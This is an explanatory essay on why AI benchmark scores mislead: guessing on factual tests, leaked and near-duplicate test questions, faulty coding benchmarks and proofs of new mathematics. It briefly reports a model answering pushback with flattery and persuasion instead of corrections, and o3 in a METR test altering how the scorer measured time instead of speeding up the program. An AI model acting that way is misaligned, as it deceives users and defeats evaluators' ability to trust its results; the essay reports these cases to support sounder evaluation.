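Factual answers can be checked against a key, but a model with a high overall score can still often guess when it doesn't know the answer. Coagulopath's fiction reviews don't measure this. The figures here come from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models. On AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, the same model at its maximum effort setting guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

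The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", and it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. It leaves out every question that the model got right. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate *h*, its share of wrong answers is

*e* = *h* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a model with a 59% hallucination rate gets 60 of 100 questions right. It gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and declines to answer 16, so its error rate over the whole test is 24%. A model with a 59% hallucination rate can make fewer mistakes than one with a rate of 11%. If the first gets 90 questions right, it gives about six wrong answers, while the second gives about seven if it gets 40 right.

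Rival models had lower rates in the firm's October tests, published in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. The effort settings differed, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 59% and 4% is large. If two models with those rates each got 60 of 100 questions right, they would know equally much, but about 72% of the answers the first gave would be correct, against 97% for the second, so a user could trust only the second without checking.

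A low hallucination rate isn't enough either, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Readers also need to know the model's accuracy. A user of the forum LessWrong called Coagulopath, presumably the blogger, made a similar distinction in a comment listed under *(1) opus45 couldn’t write code*. They suspected that a chart of models' knowledge of dated events mixed up intelligence, willingness to name a date, and willingness to make something up.

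Ordinary scoring can encourage guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds a tenth of a point on average. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model tuned for the first kind of test could climb the rankings partly by guessing more, and become less useful to anyone who needs to know which answers are guesses.

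Asking a chatbot whether it is sure may not help much. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of corrections, and did so more as they pushed back more.

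## Do leaked questions and faulty tests inflate scores?

No known post or comment by Coagulopath discusses leaked test questions or wrong answer keys, so the evidence on both comes from other people. The closest is a footnote on test awareness in the Mythos review, which says that models are "usually right" when they suspect they are being tested.

Knowing the form of a test is different from knowing its answers. A pupil who has read about exams may guess that the last question will be the hard one, but still has to solve it. New questions remove the advantage of a leaked answer key, but not a model's familiarity with tests. A model that has never seen a question but has practised on dozens of nearly identical ones is somewhere in between.

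### Copies, rewordings and shared solutions

The simplest leak is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. This was already a problem in 2023, when AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* tested GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, around when its training data ended. Given only a problem's title, it also supplied a link to the contest the problem came from. OpenAI's published Codeforces result was unaffected because the company had used recent problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly.

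A reworded copy keeps the puzzle but changes the names and setting, so a question about three trains becomes one about three ferries. The training data may also contain an even looser match, a problem that looks different but has the same solution. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into one plain list. The training data of the language model Olmo 3 includes a function that does this with quite different code. A model that learned from that function could solve the exercise without having seen MBPP.

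Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for all of these in Olmo 3's training data, which its makers publish. They call the reworded and same-solution cases "semantic duplicates". They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the text from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes altogether. A program called an embedding model turned each passage into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to passages with similar meanings. For two lists *a* and *b*, the researchers computed

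similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For each programming question, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and asked a language model whether solving the match would be enough to solve the question. A stronger model then checked the matches that the first had flagged.

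Olmo 3's training data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's makers had filtered the data to remove test questions but missed these, and have since fixed the error. The researchers who found the overlap also found semantic duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the Codeforces problems in their test set.

The ZebraLogic finding is the most damaging because it doesn't depend on what counts as a copy. The MBPP figure is less surprising, since anyone who learns to program will flatten a list at some point, and we wouldn't say that having done so before makes them cheats when they do the exercise.

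The 76% figure is also less certain than Spiesberger and colleagues suggest by calling it a lower bound. They considered up to 500 matches per problem and counted the problem if the judges marked even one as a duplicate. If the judges wrongly flagged one match in 500, and their errors were independent, about 63% of problems with 500 matches and no real duplicate would still be counted. The researchers checked 190 matches by hand, too few to rule out that error rate. But the true figure could also be higher, because the judges missed many real duplicates and the team didn't search 99% of the first-stage text. When the researchers counted only the closest match for each problem, the share fell to 28.4%.

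Ordinary filters catch few semantic duplicates. One common method removes any training passage that shares a run of 13 words with a test question, and another looks for 50 matching characters. No single filter the researchers tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. Together, the filters caught about 11% of the duplicates for Codeforces and under 1% for MBPP.

### How much do near-copies help?

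Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raised any score. Spiesberger and colleagues tested for an effect on scores by splitting benchmarks in half, training Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and testing it on the original questions from both. MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The researchers found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data, which made it a good benchmark to start with. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

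| Benchmark | Extra training on one half | Change on that half | Change on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +22 | +21 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +20 to +22 | +20 to +22 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −9 to +2 | −9 to 0 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +17 | +2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +9 | +7 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on questions it had no copies of as on questions it had copies of, so it had learned how to do MuSR questions rather than simply memorizing the answers. Training on text that merely resembled the questions barely helped. The simple formula for leaks, which assumes that only the leaked questions gain, would therefore understate the inflation here.

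The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. Their evidence for "shallow" is weaker than their evidence for the gains. The comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when random guessing would get about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The comparison test for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, consists of science questions. In programming, where the comparison was fairer, an earlier version of the paper reported that training on MBPP duplicates raised the score on a separate benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model got better at programming.

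Some of the improvement may also have come from training on a much stronger model's reasoning. The training examples included worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, and better teacher models produced larger gains.

Those experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally see, so the researchers also tried an amount they considered realistic, about four duplicates per test question in every 10,000 training examples. This raised scores on the unseen half of MuSR by 10 to 11 points in three models. The size of the effect isn't settled, because the earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 5.6 points for Olmo 3 and none for one of the others. Calling the rate realistic for MuSR is also generous, because it came from MBPP, whose exercises resemble code that programmers write every day, and the researchers had found no natural duplicates for MuSR.

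Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. They think the rise in scores comes partly from leaks and partly from real improvement. They also say it would be unfair to single out Olmo 3, since outsiders can find its leaks only because its makers published the data.

### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified has been one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works, and the fix has to pass all of them.

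OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version and keeping 500. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

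In about 49 of the 82, the tests require a detail of the solution that the bug report never mentions. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In about 26 others, the tests check for extra work. One bug report describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three separate errors, so models often fixed the error described and still failed. The remaining seven had various other faults.

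The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. It audited tasks that a model had struggled with, so it was more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that accept bad work.

If a correct solution could pass a faulty task only by luck or inside knowledge, a capable and honest model would score at most 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it failed only about 30 tasks. Even if all of those were faulty, it passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty tasks.

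This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Mythos had seen the answers. Faulty tests reject many correct solutions, but not necessarily all of them. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and a thorough programmer might notice the two unreported errors and fix them too. The audit also included tasks that o3 had solved in some of its attempts, so the audited tasks can't all have been impossible. A score above 83.6% shows that a model is good at producing code that the hidden tests accept. It may do so by remembering the original repair, by knowing the project's habits, or by guessing well.

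Memory explains at least some of it. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django, the web software involved, might have added that setting around version 4.1. A human Django expert might remember this too, but the task is set before anyone had written the fix, so the model was using information that didn't exist yet.

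OpenAI then had GPT-5 question each of three models for up to 15 turns to get it to reveal what it remembered of a benchmark task. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the repaired line of code and its line number. Claude Opus 4.5 recited word for word a programmer's comment from the original code. GPT-5.2 received a hint about a missing username and supplied the right fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned.

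GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so another model checked the conversations for leaks. The examples show convincingly that models from all three companies had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, because OpenAI published a few striking cases and no count. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but it had built the benchmark it was criticising and reported that its own model had seen tasks too.

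Leaked questions distort scores most when the tests are faulty. If a task requires a name that can't be guessed, a model may be able to pass only if the answer was in its training data. Two equally skilled models could then score several points apart because their training data differed.

Anthropic replies in the system card for Mythos that the model's SWE-bench results hold up after allowing for contamination. The usual check is to discard every task on which a model seems to be remembering the answer and see whether its lead survives on the rest. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the whole score is memory, but it is less useful against semantic duplicates, because a model that learned from one needn't reproduce any recognisable text. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filter Anthropic described for Opus 4.5's training data, it caught fewer than 1% of the semantic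 duplicates they had found. A model that scores 90% on SWE-bench Verified is almost certainly a better programmer than one that scores 40%, but a lead of 93% over 90% could easily come from remembering a few fixes.

### Faults can push a score either way

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that seemed to have fewer leaks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, then reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Human-supervised AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249.

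Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass, whereas most of those in the earlier audit had the opposite fault. The engineers classified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Because these tasks are too easy to pass, we can't treat 70% as the highest score an honest model could get on SWE-Bench Pro.

In a forum thread called *I want a new bench*, one programmer complained that the strict tasks require a model to guess something it "cannot possibly know", whereas at work you could look at the failing test and change your code. The same comment says Anthropic's Claude Fable got only about 72% on SWE-Bench Pro's hidden tasks, which the programmer found mildly reassuring. OpenAI hadn't audited those tasks, so nobody can say how many are broken, or whether the lower score means the public ones have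 leaked.

Repairing a benchmark can raise scores. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to complete by typing commands. According to Backlist's *Agentic benchmarks are riddled with defects*, its maintainers fixed 31% of the tasks, and every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, though the model had not changed. Terminal-Bench's faults had made models look worse than they were, and someone who compared an old score with a new one would have mistaken the repairs for progress.

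Wrong answer keys also mostly lower good models' scores. More than a thousand experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions that offered question writers $500,000 in prizes. Even so, Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that FutureHouse researchers judged about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers "likely wrong". If they are right, a perfect chemist would score only around 70% on the chemistry questions. The estimate is tentative and covers only two subjects, so it shouldn't be used to correct overall scores.

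A model can also tamper with the scoring. Gabor describes a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, it changed how the scorer measured time. The score would have been worthless if nobody had checked how the model got it, even though no question had leaked and no answer was wrong.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Leaked questions and faulty tests are good reasons to distrust a small lead on a popular benchmark, but they are a poor explanation for the largest gains. By Todd's figures, models' scores on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

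OpenAI funded FrontierMath, so a leak is hard to rule out entirely. But if leaks usually caused saturation, benchmarks with private questions should take longer to saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that keeping the questions private did little to prevent saturation. Semantic duplicates could still help a model on a private test, but it is at least as likely that the models had become good enough to pass.

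The best evidence comes from new mathematics, where there is no answer key to leak. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, working on its own, produced the initial proof of the first theorem in a 2026 number theory paper. The paper's human authors used some of the AI's proofs as starting points, contributed ideas to others, and wrote and checked the final versions. The Millennium Prize problem that Todd credits to AI is a far more famous case. A new proof requires combining methods in a way that no training text had shown, though the models had surely read about the methods themselves, as any mathematician has. A problem believed to be open may occasionally have a forgotten solution in an old journal.

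Such proofs show that high scores in mathematics don't come from memory alone. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable a model is from day to day. A mathematician can discard any number of failed proofs, but someone who asks a model to organise a trip wants it to succeed the first time. If the job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all of them right only about two times in three.
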